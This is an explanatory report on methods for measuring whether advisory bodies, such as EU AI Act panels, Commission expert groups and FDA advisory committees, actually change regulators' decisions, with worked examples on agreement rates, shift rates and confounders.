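# Measuring whether advisory bodies change technology regulators' decisions

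## What are advisory bodies, and when does advice count as influence?

An advisory body is a group that gives a public authority advice it is free to reject. Governments use these bodies when a rule depends on knowledge their own officials lack, or when they want to hear from the people the rule will affect. In technology policy, the members may be engineers, lawyers, company representatives, campaigners or academics. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, runs around 660 expert groups and 460 sub-groups, according to its *Reply by the Commission on a request for information*, sent in 2025 to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration. The Commission added that the groups' output never binds it.

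That freedom makes it hard to establish the effect of advice. A rule can match the advice for unrelated reasons, and advice can change a rule without leaving any record. The same difficulty applies to the panels that now advise governments on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### Four kinds of advisory body

A temporary expert group forms for one task and then dissolves. The European Commission's *Horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) cover these groups as well as groups with no end date. Members can be individuals who must act independently, individuals who represent an interest shared by several stakeholders, organisations such as companies or universities, national authorities, or other public bodies. The group works at the request of a Commission department, or at the request of its own chair with the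 department's agreement. It normally adopts its reports and recommendations by consensus. If it votes, members who voted against or abstained may annex their reasons. The High-Level Expert Group on AI was a temporary group whose 52 members advised the Commission from 2018 to 2020.

The department writes the group's mandate and has a large say in who joins, so it can get advice it agrees with even when it acts in good faith. If its decision later matches that advice, the match may reflect little more than its choice of advisers. Researchers call this a selection effect.

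A standing scientific panel stays in place and takes up questions as they arise. *Article 68* of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, provides for one to support enforcement of the law. The Commission selects its members for their up-to-date scientific or technical expertise, and its regulation on the panel states that they should be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). Sixty people now serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They warn the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, about systemic risks and advise it on how to evaluate and classify models. Their advice is therefore narrower than a set of policy recommendations and can concern a single model. On 9 October 2026, the panel held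 a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of AI models.

A stakeholder forum draws its members from the groups that a rule affects. The AI Act has one too, and the Commission announced the appointment of both bodies in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The forum has 174 members from industry, civil society and academia, whom the Commission picked from more than 700 applicants, according to the Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. *Article 67* of the act requires the membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The forum gives opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the AI Board of member-state representatives asks for them. Three European standards organisations hold permanent seats. They also write technical standards, so they can affect how the law works in practice independently of the forum's opinions.

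An open discussion forum has no fixed membership. The main example is the Internet Governance Forum, which the United Nations has convened every year since 2006. Governments, companies, engineers and activists attend and debate, but they do not negotiate a binding text. The forum fits the definition of an advisory body only loosely, because its discussions are not directed at any particular authority. Participants may or may not take ideas from the forum to a ministry or regulator.

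### Where advice can enter a rule

Advice can reach a rule at five stages:

- **Agenda:** officials or politicians decide whether a problem needs a rule at all.
- **Proposal:** they choose an approach, for example a ban, a licence or a duty to disclose.
- **Draft text:** drafters settle the definitions, thresholds and exceptions.
- **Final text:** those with the power to adopt the rule amend it and vote.
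- **Enforcement:** officials interpret the rule and apply it to particular companies and products.

Under the Commission's 2016 rules, expert groups can help prepare legislative proposals and policy initiatives, and can advise on how to carry out existing laws. They can also advise on delegated acts, which are detailed measures that the Commission adopts under powers granted by a law. The rules list no role for them when the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, negotiate the final text of a law.

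A study that looks at only one stage of policymaking can easily reach the wrong conclusion about influence. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) gives the example of a researcher who sees a directive pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups had no effect. The groups may have shaped the text before the Commission approved it, and so had no reason to lobby afterwards. Similarly, an advisory body that falls silent once a proposal is out may already have influenced it.

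It also matters whether the body being advised is a legislature or a regulator. A legislature makes laws, while a regulator applies them and often fills in details under powers the legislature has given it. The Commission does some of both. It drafts laws that Parliament and the Council then amend and adopt, and since August 2026 its AI Office has enforced the AI Act together with national authorities. Much of the evidence on AI advice concerns legislatures, or the Commission as a drafter of laws, so it applies only partly to regulators. When a recommendation shapes a Commission draft, politicians who never asked for it can remove it during negotiations, whereas advice on whether a particular model poses a systemic risk goes to the office that will decide.

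### Access, agreement, traceability and influence

Suppose a man asks his neighbour Anna what colour to paint his fence. She suggests green, he writes "green paint, Anna's idea" on his shopping list, and he paints the fence green. Anna had access to him, his decision agreed with her advice, and the list makes the advice traceable. None of this shows whether Anna influenced him. If he already had green paint in the shed, the fence would have been green without her. If he had planned to paint it white, and her remark about mud made him choose grey, she influenced the outcome even though he rejected her colour.

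Influence here means the difference between the decision an authority took and the one it would have taken without the advice. Nobody can observe the second decision, which is called the counterfactual. Political scientists who study lobbying use similar definitions. Dür treats influence as a causal link between what an actor wants and what happens. Dür and De Bièvre (2008), in *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, define it as control over political outcomes, and count actors as powerful if they bring outcomes closer to their ideal. The counterfactual definition is more convenient for advisory bodies, because a scientific panel may have no stake in the result and its advice may still change the decision, even in a direction the panel dislikes. It also covers a case Dür describes, in which a group fails to get its way but prevents a worse outcome that others were pushing for.

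Access is the easiest of the four to count, which may be why researchers have studied it so often. Dür and De Bièvre complained that European scholars were examining how interest groups gain access instead of studying influence directly. Access and influence are related to some extent. Logeart (2025) compared similar organisations and found that those with access to EU policymakers were more likely to succeed in their lobbying, especially if they had more meetings or met more senior officials. Using the turnover of policymakers between terms of office, she found that political connections explained most of this effect, more than the information organisations passed on. Lobbyists are not advisers, and the organisations may have differed in ways the comparison missed. Still, the finding counts against the assumption that access gives experts influence because of what they say.

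The agreement rate is the share of decisions that match the advice. A match does not show that the advice had influence, because the decision may have been made for other reasons. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) uses a survey in which leaders of interest groups in eight European political systems described how far policy during the Covid-19 pandemic had gone their way. Larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. These are the leaders' own perceptions, but they are consistent with governments favouring economically important interests unprompted. Dür and De Bièvre note that a group may also look more influential than it is when the public shares its position. Researchers have several methods for separating influence from agreement, each with weaknesses.

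Traceability is the extent to which an outsider can follow a piece of advice to the point where the authority adopted, altered or refused it. The European Ombudsman closed an inquiry in 2017 with recommendations meant to let the public learn whose viewpoints had influenced the Commission. Progress since then has been partial. The Commission told the Ombudsman in its 2025 reply that it often informs expert groups how it will take their views into account, but that it has no guidance for departments on reporting back and no general practice of answering comments one by one. Its stated reason was that the advice does not bind it. People who answer a public consultation get more feedback. The Commission normally publishes a factual summary within eight weeks of the closing date, and later a report that analyses the responses. For delegated acts, a stricter rule covers only meetings with national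 experts. Officials must state how they will take those experts' views into consideration, and the minutes must record it.

### What authorities want from experts

Authorities consult experts for several reasons, only some of which involve learning. The National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) concluded that the "use" of science is an elusive idea that changes with the observer and the setting. Carol Weiss, an American specialist in policy research, distinguished seven meanings of "use" in a 1979 article, and Christina Boswell, a political scientist at Edinburgh, later identified three functions of expert knowledge in government. Together, their work gives four uses that matter here.

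The first use of advice is to solve a problem, when officials have a decision to make, lack a fact, and ask someone who knows. Weiss thought this was rarer than researchers hoped, according to AcaWiki's summary of her article *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. It requires a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information, clear findings that arrive while officials are still deciding, and no strong political interest on the other side. Where studies did affect decisions directly, the decisions were usually narrow and low-level. This kind of use should change the final rule, for example by adding a threshold, test method or definition that was absent from the draft before the advice and present in the one after it. Outsiders can see the change only if both drafts are public. If an adviser persuades a department to leave out a bad clause, the only sign is that the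 clause is missing.

Boswell (2008) argues in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* that an organisation that consults experts to improve its work has no particular interest in publicising the fact. Authorities that learn more from their advisers may therefore be less open about consulting them.

Experts can also change how officials understand a problem. Weiss called this enlightenment and thought it was the more common effect. Conaway quotes her view that officials use research mainly "to orient themselves to problems". According to Daviter's *The political use of knowledge in the policy process* (2015), Weiss estimated that decision-makers might take five to ten years, or longer, to respond to consistent evidence, and later scholars have had little success in explaining how this happens. Advice can have a great deal of influence in this way and still be almost impossible to trace.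 For example, a regulator might start classifying products by the harm they can do instead of the technology inside them, yet no clause of the resulting rule would lead back to any one report.

In the third use, an authority that has already made up its mind looks for evidence to support its position. Boswell calls this the substantiating function and expects it where a policy is contested and the opponents accept evidence as a way of settling the dispute. This use leaves many traces, such as citations in the memorandum that accompanies a proposal, quotations in speeches and perhaps borrowed wording, even though the advice hasn't changed the authority's position. The advice can still change the outcome, because a Commission proposal needs the votes of Parliament and the Council, and a well-chosen study can win some of those votes. Daviter objects that scholars have defined this political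 use too narrowly. In his account, rival organisations also use expertise to establish who gets to decide an issue, and a change in who decides can change policy much more than any single recommendation.

In the fourth use, legitimising, officials consult experts to lend authority to a decision, or to the body that makes it, without learning from them. Boswell's main case is the European Migration Network, which the Commission set up in 2002, officially to supply research that would improve EU policy. She interviewed nine Commission and national officials, collected questionnaires from ten, and sat in on three of the network's meetings. Apart from the handful who ran the network, few officials knew its studies. One study, on how member states receive asylum seekers, came out when the relevant directive was already in force. The Commission nevertheless printed brochures in large numbers and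 sent the reports to members of the European Parliament with covering letters from a director-general. Boswell chose the case because its features made symbolic use likely, so it shows that such use happens but not how often. She also found that the Commission's aims shifted over time, towards studies timed for upcoming proposals and topics that would help its side of an argument. The same body can be used in different ways over time, or by different officials.

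Governments under pressure normally use advice for several purposes at once. Boswell's *The return of the expert* (2020) describes how British ministers handling Covid-19 needed scientific advice to control the epidemic, cited it against opponents, and displayed it at daily press conferences as proof of competence. Boswell suspected that they also wanted to be able to blame the advice if things went wrong. Where legitimation is the only purpose, any trace of the advice will be in the preamble or the press release, and the operative clauses will stay as officials had already drafted them.

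## How can influence be measured, and why is agreement not enough?

Nobody can observe what a regulator would have decided without the advice, so researchers measure influence indirectly, in six main ways. They count how often decisions match advice, measure how close an outcome is to what the adviser wanted, ask the people involved, reconstruct a decision from documents and interviews, compare the wording of texts, or count the recommendations an authority adopted. Most of these methods come from research on lobbying, and Dür reviewed three of them. Each method tends to err in its own way, so two careful studies of the same committee can reach opposite conclusions.

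### The agreement rate and the shift rate

An outsider can calculate an agreement rate for any body that publishes its advice, using only a list of recommendations and a list of decisions. The rate does not measure whether the advice changed those decisions, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a regulator must make 100 yes-or-no decisions. Before the advisers meet, the staff write down what they intend to do in each case and seal the record. The advisers' recommendations match the staff's intentions in 80 cases and differ in 20. In the 80 undisputed cases, the regulator does what its staff intended. In the 20 disputed cases, it follows the advisers in 10 and keeps to the staff's original position in 10.

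The final decisions match the advice in 90 of 100 cases, an agreement rate of 90%. But if the sealed record shows what the regulator would have done on its own, the advice changed at most 10 decisions. The agreement rate would still have been 80% if the regulator had never opened the advisers' report.

The shift rate is the share of disputed cases in which the regulator moved to the advisers' side. Here it is 10/20, or 50%. If the advisers agree with the sealed position in A cases and disagree in D, and the regulator moves in S of the disputed ones, then:

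- agreement rate = (A + S) / (A + D)
- shift rate = S / D

A like-minded panel can be enough to produce a large A, which raises the agreement rate without affecting the shift rate. A second invented regulator, whose advisers disagree with its staff much more often, shows the difference.

| | Regulator 1 | Regulator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers agree with the sealed position | 80 | 20 |
| Advisers disagree | 20 | 80 |
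| Regulator moves to the advisers' side | 10 | 40 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 60% |
| Shift rate | 50% | 50% |
| Decisions that advice can have changed | at most 10 | at most 40 |

Regulator 1 looks far more attentive when the two are ranked by agreement, but Regulator 2's advisers may have changed four times as many decisions. The shift rate should be reported with the number of disputes, since a rate of 50% could rest on one case out of two.

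Even the shift rate overstates influence if other causes moved the regulator. Between the sealing of the record and the decision, new test results may arrive, a court may rule, a minister may resign, or the staff may reconsider. To allow for this, a researcher needs similar cases in which the regulator took no advice. Suppose the staff abandoned their sealed position in 15% of those cases. They would then probably have abandoned about 3 of the 20 disputed positions anyway, which leaves about 7 changes to attribute to the advice. That estimate is still too high, because advisers are most likely to disagree on close calls, where staff are also more likely to change their own minds.

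The ceiling of 10 can also be too low. In one of the 80 undisputed cases, a company might have pressed for a reversal after the staff sealed their position, and the panel's support might have helped the staff hold firm. The advice would then have mattered even though the final decision matched the sealed position. The ceiling therefore assumes that the sealed position is what the regulator would have decided without the advice.

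Measures of agreement also depend on when the decisions are counted. According to RAPS's *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations*, researchers who compared the votes of the US Food and Drug Administration's outside committees with the agency's decisions noted that many approvals after a negative vote came years later, when new evidence may have emerged. Counting those approvals as rejections of the advice would be a mistake.

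### Other causes that look like influence

A confounder is a cause other than the one under study that can produce the same pattern. Four confounders are common with advisory bodies.

Shared preferences are the simplest explanation for agreement without influence. Advisers and officials often trained in the same disciplines and read the same research, so they can reach the same answer independently. A sealed record of the staff's position identifies most of these cases and places them among the 80. It can't account for evidence that reaches both sides after the staff have sealed their position. If an accident makes the news the week before a panel meets, the panel and the staff may both become stricter, and the regulator will appear to have followed its advisers.

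Selection effects arise from the choice of questions as well as members. A regulator that refers only the questions on which it expects support will see high agreement. One that refers only its hardest cases may show low agreement and a high shift rate, because its staff had not firmly decided beforehand. In either case, a researcher cannot extend the result to decisions that the regulator never referred. A report on the FDA's committees from the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2024) recommended more consistency in what the agency refers to them, which would also make the figures easier to interpret. Researchers can try to correct for selection statistically. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) used a selection model to study lobbying of the White House office that reviews draft regulations. Such a model estimates which cases enter the sample as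 well as what happens to them there, so the quality of the correction depends on how accurately the researcher describes the selection process.

Officials often serve as a committee's secretariat, prepare its papers and draft its report. A paragraph written by the department can therefore appear in the committee's report and then in the department's rule, and anyone who compares the two documents will conclude that the committee shaped the rule. Only internal drafts from before the committee's first meeting would show that the paragraph came from the department. The committee's influence can also be missed, because officials may learn something at its meetings and put it into a draft before the committee has adopted any text.

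The fourth confounder, anticipation, hides real influence. Officials who know what their advisers will object to can remove it from the draft beforehand. Dür's example is the EU's Common Agricultural Policy, where the Commission probably takes the farm lobby's reaction into account before it proposes any reform. In the 100-decision example, the sealed position would already reflect the advisers' influence, so the shift rate would be too low. American rulemaking shows signs of this. The *Conclusion* of a long study of public pressure on US agencies reports that, where an agency had already addressed environmental justice in its proposal, rules with more comments were less likely to change, and suggests that the agency had anticipated public scrutiny.

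Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* raises the opposite possibility, that agencies "over-propose" by asking for more than they want so that they can give some up and look responsive. A researcher who measures change from the published proposal would then credit commenters with a retreat the agency had planned. This is why the staff in the example seal their position instead of publishing it.

### How close the outcome lies to what the adviser wanted

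Researchers using preference attainment establish what an actor wanted, place the final decision on the same scale, and measure the gap, rather than recording only whether the two match. In more careful versions, they then try to subtract the effect of other forces.

Suppose a panel wants companies to report security breaches within 2 days. The existing law allows 58 days, the regulator's draft proposes 30, and the final rule sets 16. Measured from the draft, the rule moved 14 of the 28 days the panel wanted, or half. Measured from the existing law, it moved 42 of 56 days, or three quarters. The existing law is the reversion point, the situation that continues if nobody adopts a new rule. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) compared such measures on EU data and reports that assessments of success depend on whether they include a reversion point, but little on how they include it.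 For advisers, the draft is usually the better baseline, because the change from the existing law includes everything the regulator had already decided to do.

Researchers have applied the method to dozens of EU issues. Dür describes work by Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz, who measured, for 15 Commission proposals, how far national ministries moved towards interest groups between their first and final positions. That design resembles the shift rate. Christine Mahoney coded whether outcomes on 26 issues reflected what the groups active on them wanted. Klüver (2009), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis*, proposed using computers to estimate interest groups' positions from their documents, then comparing those positions with the final policy.

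The method's main advantage is that it can detect influence nobody saw, such as a private conversation, because any effect should show in the outcome. It also covers many cases, so some errors may cancel out. But it can't show how the influence was exerted, and a large sample doesn't correct for another cause that pushes every case the same way. It can also mislead when issues differ in importance. Dür points out that a group that succeeds on only 20% of issues may have won every one it cared about.

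Advisory bodies raise some extra difficulties. They write their recommendations down, so the researcher doesn't have to guess at their preferences, but a committee that works by consensus may adopt a compromise that none of its members wanted. It may also ask only for what it expects to get, and will then score well. An ambitious panel may score badly even if it has a lot of influence. Dür gives the example of paired comparisons, a related method that scores actors by whose position was closer to the result. Applied to the 1992 climate convention, it rated the United States as much less influential than the EU or Japan. Dür suspects this was because the method penalises extreme positions, however far their holders moved the outcome. A scientific panel that answers a factual question may have no preferred outcome to compare with the result.

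### Asking the people involved

Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask advisers, other participants or outside experts who had influence. The answers give what Dür calls attributed influence. This method is fairly cheap, and it can cover every channel at once because respondents can judge that a committee mattered without knowing whether it worked through a report or a phone call.

Asking people how much influence an advisory body had produces a record of their perceptions. Advisers may exaggerate their role to justify the time they spent, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. In Dür's work with Dirk De Bièvre on EU trade policy, non-governmental organisations complained that business had the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of non-governmental organisations. Outside experts may generalise from one famous case or repeat earlier studies. The answers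 also seldom show what changed in the rule.

Decision-makers have biases of their own. Dür cites the observation that lobbyists claim impact while officials claim to be free from outside influence. With advisory bodies, an official's incentive may be reversed, because a department that set up a panel to lend authority to its decisions has reason to describe the panel as influential. Surveys are more useful for learning what kind of advice officials think they can use. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rachel Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

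### Reconstructing the decision

Process tracing comes closest to what a detective does. The researcher collects drafts, minutes, correspondence and interviews, and tries to establish each step between the advice and the decision. For an advisory body, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. Date every draft and find the last one written before the advice arrived and the first one written after it.
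2. List what changed between those two drafts.
3. Look for the reasons officials gave at the time for each change.
4. Check whether anyone else had asked for the same change, or whether officials had planned it earlier.
5. Ask the people involved about the gaps, and compare their answers with the documents.

The fourth step matters most. A change that closely follows the advice is weak evidence of influence if three companies and a parliamentary committee had also requested it. An email in which an official tells a colleague that the panel's report changed their mind is much stronger evidence, but such emails rarely become public.

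Dür's main example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of company leaders, and its part in the Single European Act, the treaty that relaunched European integration in the mid-1980s. As evidence, Cowles used the group's access to decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and timing. Each of these would also fit if governments had already wanted a single market and found industrialists to support it, so the case for influence depends on how well the researcher has tested that alternative.

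The method suits single decisions and can handle several rival explanations. It most often fails when the important conversation took place in private, because a strict researcher will find no evidence for that step and conclude that there was no influence. Dür warns against drawing that conclusion from a lack of proof. Interviewees also forget, and they make past events sound neater than they were. In studies of the EU, the easiest people to reach are Commission officials in Brussels, who may prefer one version of events.

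Researchers also have no agreed standard for how much influence is a lot. Dür discusses a study of an oil-shipping forum that achieved its aims of stopping a European compensation fund for pollution damage and moving decisions to the international level. The study's author still judged the forum not particularly influential because its successes concerned technical questions. Dür thinks a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential. This disagreement matters for technology regulation because much of the advice regulators receive is technical, and a definition or test method can determine which companies a rule covers.

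Process tracing takes so much work per case that researchers study only a few cases, and they tend to choose controversial ones. Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it, and therefore recommends combining them. One combined method, the EAR instrument, compares the actors' view of their own influence with other participants' view of it, then checks both by process tracing. Dür concedes that combining methods takes even more evidence per case, and that researchers have no settled rule for what to do when the methods give different results.

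### Shared wording and adopted recommendations

Text reuse is the most concrete kind of trace. A program searches an advisory report and a later rule for identical or nearly identical passages. It needs only the two documents, can process thousands of pages, and returns passages that a reader can check. A long, unusual phrase that appears first in the report and then in the rule is good evidence of a connection.

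Shared wording is better evidence that a committee's advice and a regulator's decision are connected than that the advice influenced the decision. Both phrases may come from an international standard or an older law, or the committee may have taken its phrase from a draft that officials showed it. Comparing wording also misses advice that officials adopted in their own words, and advice to delete a clause.

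Two rules can also have similar wording but different requirements. Changing "within 72 hours" to "within 72 days" replaces a single word but changes almost the whole meaning. Fan and Yao (2026) faced this problem in *Who Gets Heeded?*, which compares proposed and final EPA rules. They compared the rules one obligation at a time, defining an obligation as a single clause that requires, forbids or permits something. A program scored how similar each proposed obligation was to its final version and sorted the changes into mere edits and changes of substance. Fan and Yao then read a sample without seeing the program's labels and judged whether a regulated company would have to behave differently.

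The two readers agreed closely on that distinction, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). The program's kappa against their final judgement was 0.137. It had labelled 58 of the most heavily discussed obligations as mere edits, and only 15 remained in that category after the readers' corrections. The test compared two versions of the same rule, but a similarity score between an advisory report and a rule would have the same weakness.

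Counting adopted recommendations requires a human reader, who splits a report into separate recommendations, decides whether the authority adopted each one in full, in part or not at all, and calculates the share adopted. Shapiro applied a similar method to public comments on 12 American rules. Agencies made changes on 42% of the 708 issues he identified in the comments. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, while requests for substantive change succeeded significantly less often.

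Shapiro's breakdown shows why the overall share of recommendations adopted can mislead. A body that asks mostly for clarifications will outscore one that asks an authority to change its mind. The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the report and how they score a recommendation so vague that any rule would satisfy it. Adoption also shows only agreement. If the authority had already planned to do half of what the report recommends, that half still counts as success.

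### What studies of public comments reveal about citations

Advisory reports are usually too few for statistical analysis, so the largest body of evidence on how regulators treat outside input concerns public comments in the United States. A federal agency making a binding rule normally has to publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone, and consider them before issuing the final text. Commenters differ from an advisory body because nobody appoints them and they don't deliberate. But the agency is free to reject what they ask for, and both the proposed and final rules are public.

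The final rule usually comes with a long explanation in which the agency discusses comments it received, but a citation there does not show that the comment influenced the rule. In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love tested whether citations indicate influence, using 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly comments from well-resourced groups.

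Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping their freedom over policy. They have good reason to, because American administrative law requires them to respond to significant comments, a duty that Levin (2025) examines in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*. Shapiro's results fit this explanation. Agencies wrote much more detailed replies to comments on a rule's legal foundation than to other comments, yet rarely changed policy because of them. A long reply may therefore mean that the agency expected a lawsuit.

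The remaining third of citations does not measure influence either, because the agency may have changed the text for another reason and cited a comment that happened to support the change. A citation without a change is not always a refusal, since a commenter who supports the proposal may not ask for any change. Kinnard (2026) still uses citations to measure how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, responds to members of Congress, and finds that it responds more to better comments than to more powerful members. Given Love's evidence, some of those responses may be reasoned refusals.

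Changes to the text also need a baseline, because agencies revise a great deal without any prompting from commenters. Leahey reports in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* that most obligations do not survive as proposed. This may overstate the change, since his method matches sentence structure and an agency can reword a duty without altering it. Fan and Yao added a language model to recognise reworded duties and still found heavy revision among 12,243 proposed obligations in 29 EPA rulemakings. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more comments addressed, and 51.5% of the rest.

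Commenters can't be credited with the whole 69%, because the rate for the other obligations was only 17.5 points lower. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the association was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real effect. Heavily discussed rules may simply change more. Opposition made no clear difference either. The EPA revised 62.3% of obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3% of those that at least one supported.

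The study found that most revisions fell on obligations that no commenter had addressed. This is less surprising given that commenters addressed only 5.6% of the obligations by the study's count, though its program may have missed some. The background rate of revision, about one half, is more useful for studying advisory bodies. If a committee recommends changing a clause and the clause changes, there was a roughly even chance that it would have changed in some way without the committee, at least in rules like these. A researcher would have to show that it changed in the direction the committee wanted.

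Some studies find that outside input is associated with real change. *Comments that Count* examines SEC rules on corporate governance and reports that letters from public companies were more likely to be cited and to lead to material changes in line with the companies' positions, especially when they favoured management. This doesn't contradict Love, whose result is an average over many rules, since letters can matter more in one field than they do on average. But the companies may have been asking for changes the SEC was already inclined to make. A second SEC study, which used language models to code more than 65,000 comment letters on 417 proposed rules, gives reason to suspect this. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, the views of well-resourced actors tended to appear in the proposals as well as the final rules, so comments on the proposals can't have been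 what put them there.

A proposal may already reflect influence from earlier meetings. Libgober (2023) points out that firms and interest groups meet regulators extensively while a rule is still in development. Studies of comments miss these meetings because they leave few written records and take place before the proposal that researchers use as their baseline. The gap would be wider for European expert groups, which do most of their work before the Commission publishes a proposal.

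Sending an agency more comments seems to have little effect on its decisions. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* describes an analysis of about 1,000 campaigns aimed at 21 EPA rules, in which the agency acknowledged the campaigns but made no substantive changes in response. The chapter *Policy Influence*, which combines hand-coding with computational text analysis, also finds little evidence that pressure campaigns make lobbying more successful.

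For AI, the evidence covers what commenters cite, not whether their comments influence agencies. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantive comments from 40 dockets, the public files that US agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information, and recorded which sources the commenters cited. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from companies. Thirty-eight organisations made more than half of all citations by organisations to their own work.

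These findings describe the evidence that commenters supplied. Many of the proposals and requests have not led to regulation, so the authors had no outcome against which to test influence. They also included only dockets to which the government later responded with a document such as guidance or a report, which leaves out consultations that received no such response. Using the volume of evidence to measure influence would rank universities above companies, yet the authors note that AI companies have an enormous advantage in other channels, including lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

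### The missing experiment

A randomized experiment would settle much of this. If questions were sent to an advisory body at random, the cases without advice would show what the regulator does on its own, and shared preferences and selection would affect both groups equally. No such field experiment appears to exist for any advisory body and regulator. There also doesn't seem to be a good natural experiment, in which an accident such as a cancelled meeting effectively randomizes which questions receive advice. The closest equivalent is Logeart's use of turnover among EU policymakers, but it concerns lobbyists, not advisory bodies.

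*Innovation Adoption by Committee*, a working paper on the FDA's advisory committees, comes closest to measuring an advisory body's influence. It uses a structural model, in which the researchers write equations for how committee members learn from each other and vote, fit them to transcripts of real meetings, and calculate what would have happened under different rules. They found that deliberation significantly increased the accuracy of decisions. The calculated outcomes are only as reliable as the assumptions in the equations, and a regulator can still ignore a more accurate committee.

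In a laboratory, researchers can control who receives advice, but the setting is artificial. Plott and Llewellyn (2015), in *Information transfer and aggregation in an uninformed committee*, had a committee of five vote on two public goods after hearing from two experts with known and opposing biases. Only the experts knew the facts on which the members' interests depended, and they did not report them truthfully. This is a reason for caution about advisers with a stake in the outcome, but unlike a real regulator, the committee had no lawyers, no ministers and no previous drafts to defend.

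## How often do regulators follow advice that is put on record?

Researchers have measured agreement between a regulator and its advisers most thoroughly at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Its advisory committees consist mainly of outside doctors and scientists, with some members who represent patients, consumers or industry. A committee normally meets in public, hears the evidence on a product and votes on questions from the agency, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA then makes its own decision, which anyone can compare with the vote.

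The regulator's decision matches the advisory body's vote in roughly eight or nine cases out of ten, depending on who counts and when the count ends. Regulators closer to digital technology also receive formal advice, but it is much harder to calculate a rate from their records.

### Two counts of agreement

In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined every FDA committee meeting from 2008 through 2015. Committees voted at 376 of them, on devices as well as drugs. The agency departed from the recommendation in 22% of cases. Departures were more common when the committee was divided, and on safety questions such as whether to add a warning to a label. They were no more common when advisers had conflicts of interest or the media had covered the product.

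Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, collected the minutes of 409 meetings held from 2010 to 2021 by the 18 committees that advise the FDA on human drugs. They excluded 82 meetings where the advisers didn't vote on any regulatory action, as well as tied votes, votes that a later meeting had overridden, and a few cases they could not classify. By 30 November 2022, the FDA had acted in line with 262 of the remaining 298 votes (88%).

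For first approvals of drugs, Daval and colleagues took the measurement one year after each vote and again in November 2022. The last two rows of the table were calculated by subtraction from their figures.

| First approvals | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Committee against, FDA did not approve | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
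| Agreement rate | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |
| Disagreements where the FDA was stricter | 22 | 5 |
| Disagreements where the FDA was more lenient | 8 | 20 |

The agreement rate is nearly the same at both dates, but the direction of the disagreements changes. After one year, the FDA was the stricter side in 22 of 30 disagreements, or 73%. Zhang and colleagues, who also stopped counting after a year, put the share at 75% across all their cases. By November 2022, the FDA was the more lenient side in 20 of 25 disagreements. Most of the difference between the two papers' conclusions about whether the agency is more cautious than its advisers comes from the length of the follow-up.

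The extra time matters because a company whose drug fails can run another trial and apply again. Among drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. The 88% at one year, rather than the later 67%, is therefore the better guide to how often the FDA accepted a "no" on the evidence it had at the time.

The follow-up period does not explain the gap between the 78% and 88% totals, since it changes the overall figure for first approvals by only two points. Safety votes explain some of the gap. RAPS, quoting Zhang, reports that the FDA did not follow 13 of 27 safety recommendations, in 12 cases because it had not taken the recommended action within a year. Daval and colleagues found that it did not follow only 3 of 26. If Zhang and colleagues had also found 3, ten more of their 376 cases would have counted as followed,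 raising their total by less than three points.

Several other differences could explain the rest. Daval and colleagues left out devices and ties, and they counted a meeting with several votes as favourable if one of the relevant votes favoured the product. A later study, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also excluded devices and found a similar rate, with agreement within 12 months in 75 of 88 meetings (85%). It counted three ties as disagreements, and without them the rate would be 88%. The exclusion of devices is therefore a plausible explanation, although the published totals don't show how much each difference contributes.

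### What the FDA would have scored without listening

The FDA agreed with 88% of the 207 committee votes on first approvals. A regulator that approved every drug regardless of the advice would have agreed with 147 of them, or 71%. The FDA's rate was higher mainly because it turned down 40 of the drugs that committees had opposed, and its own reviewers may well have intended to turn down many of those anyway.

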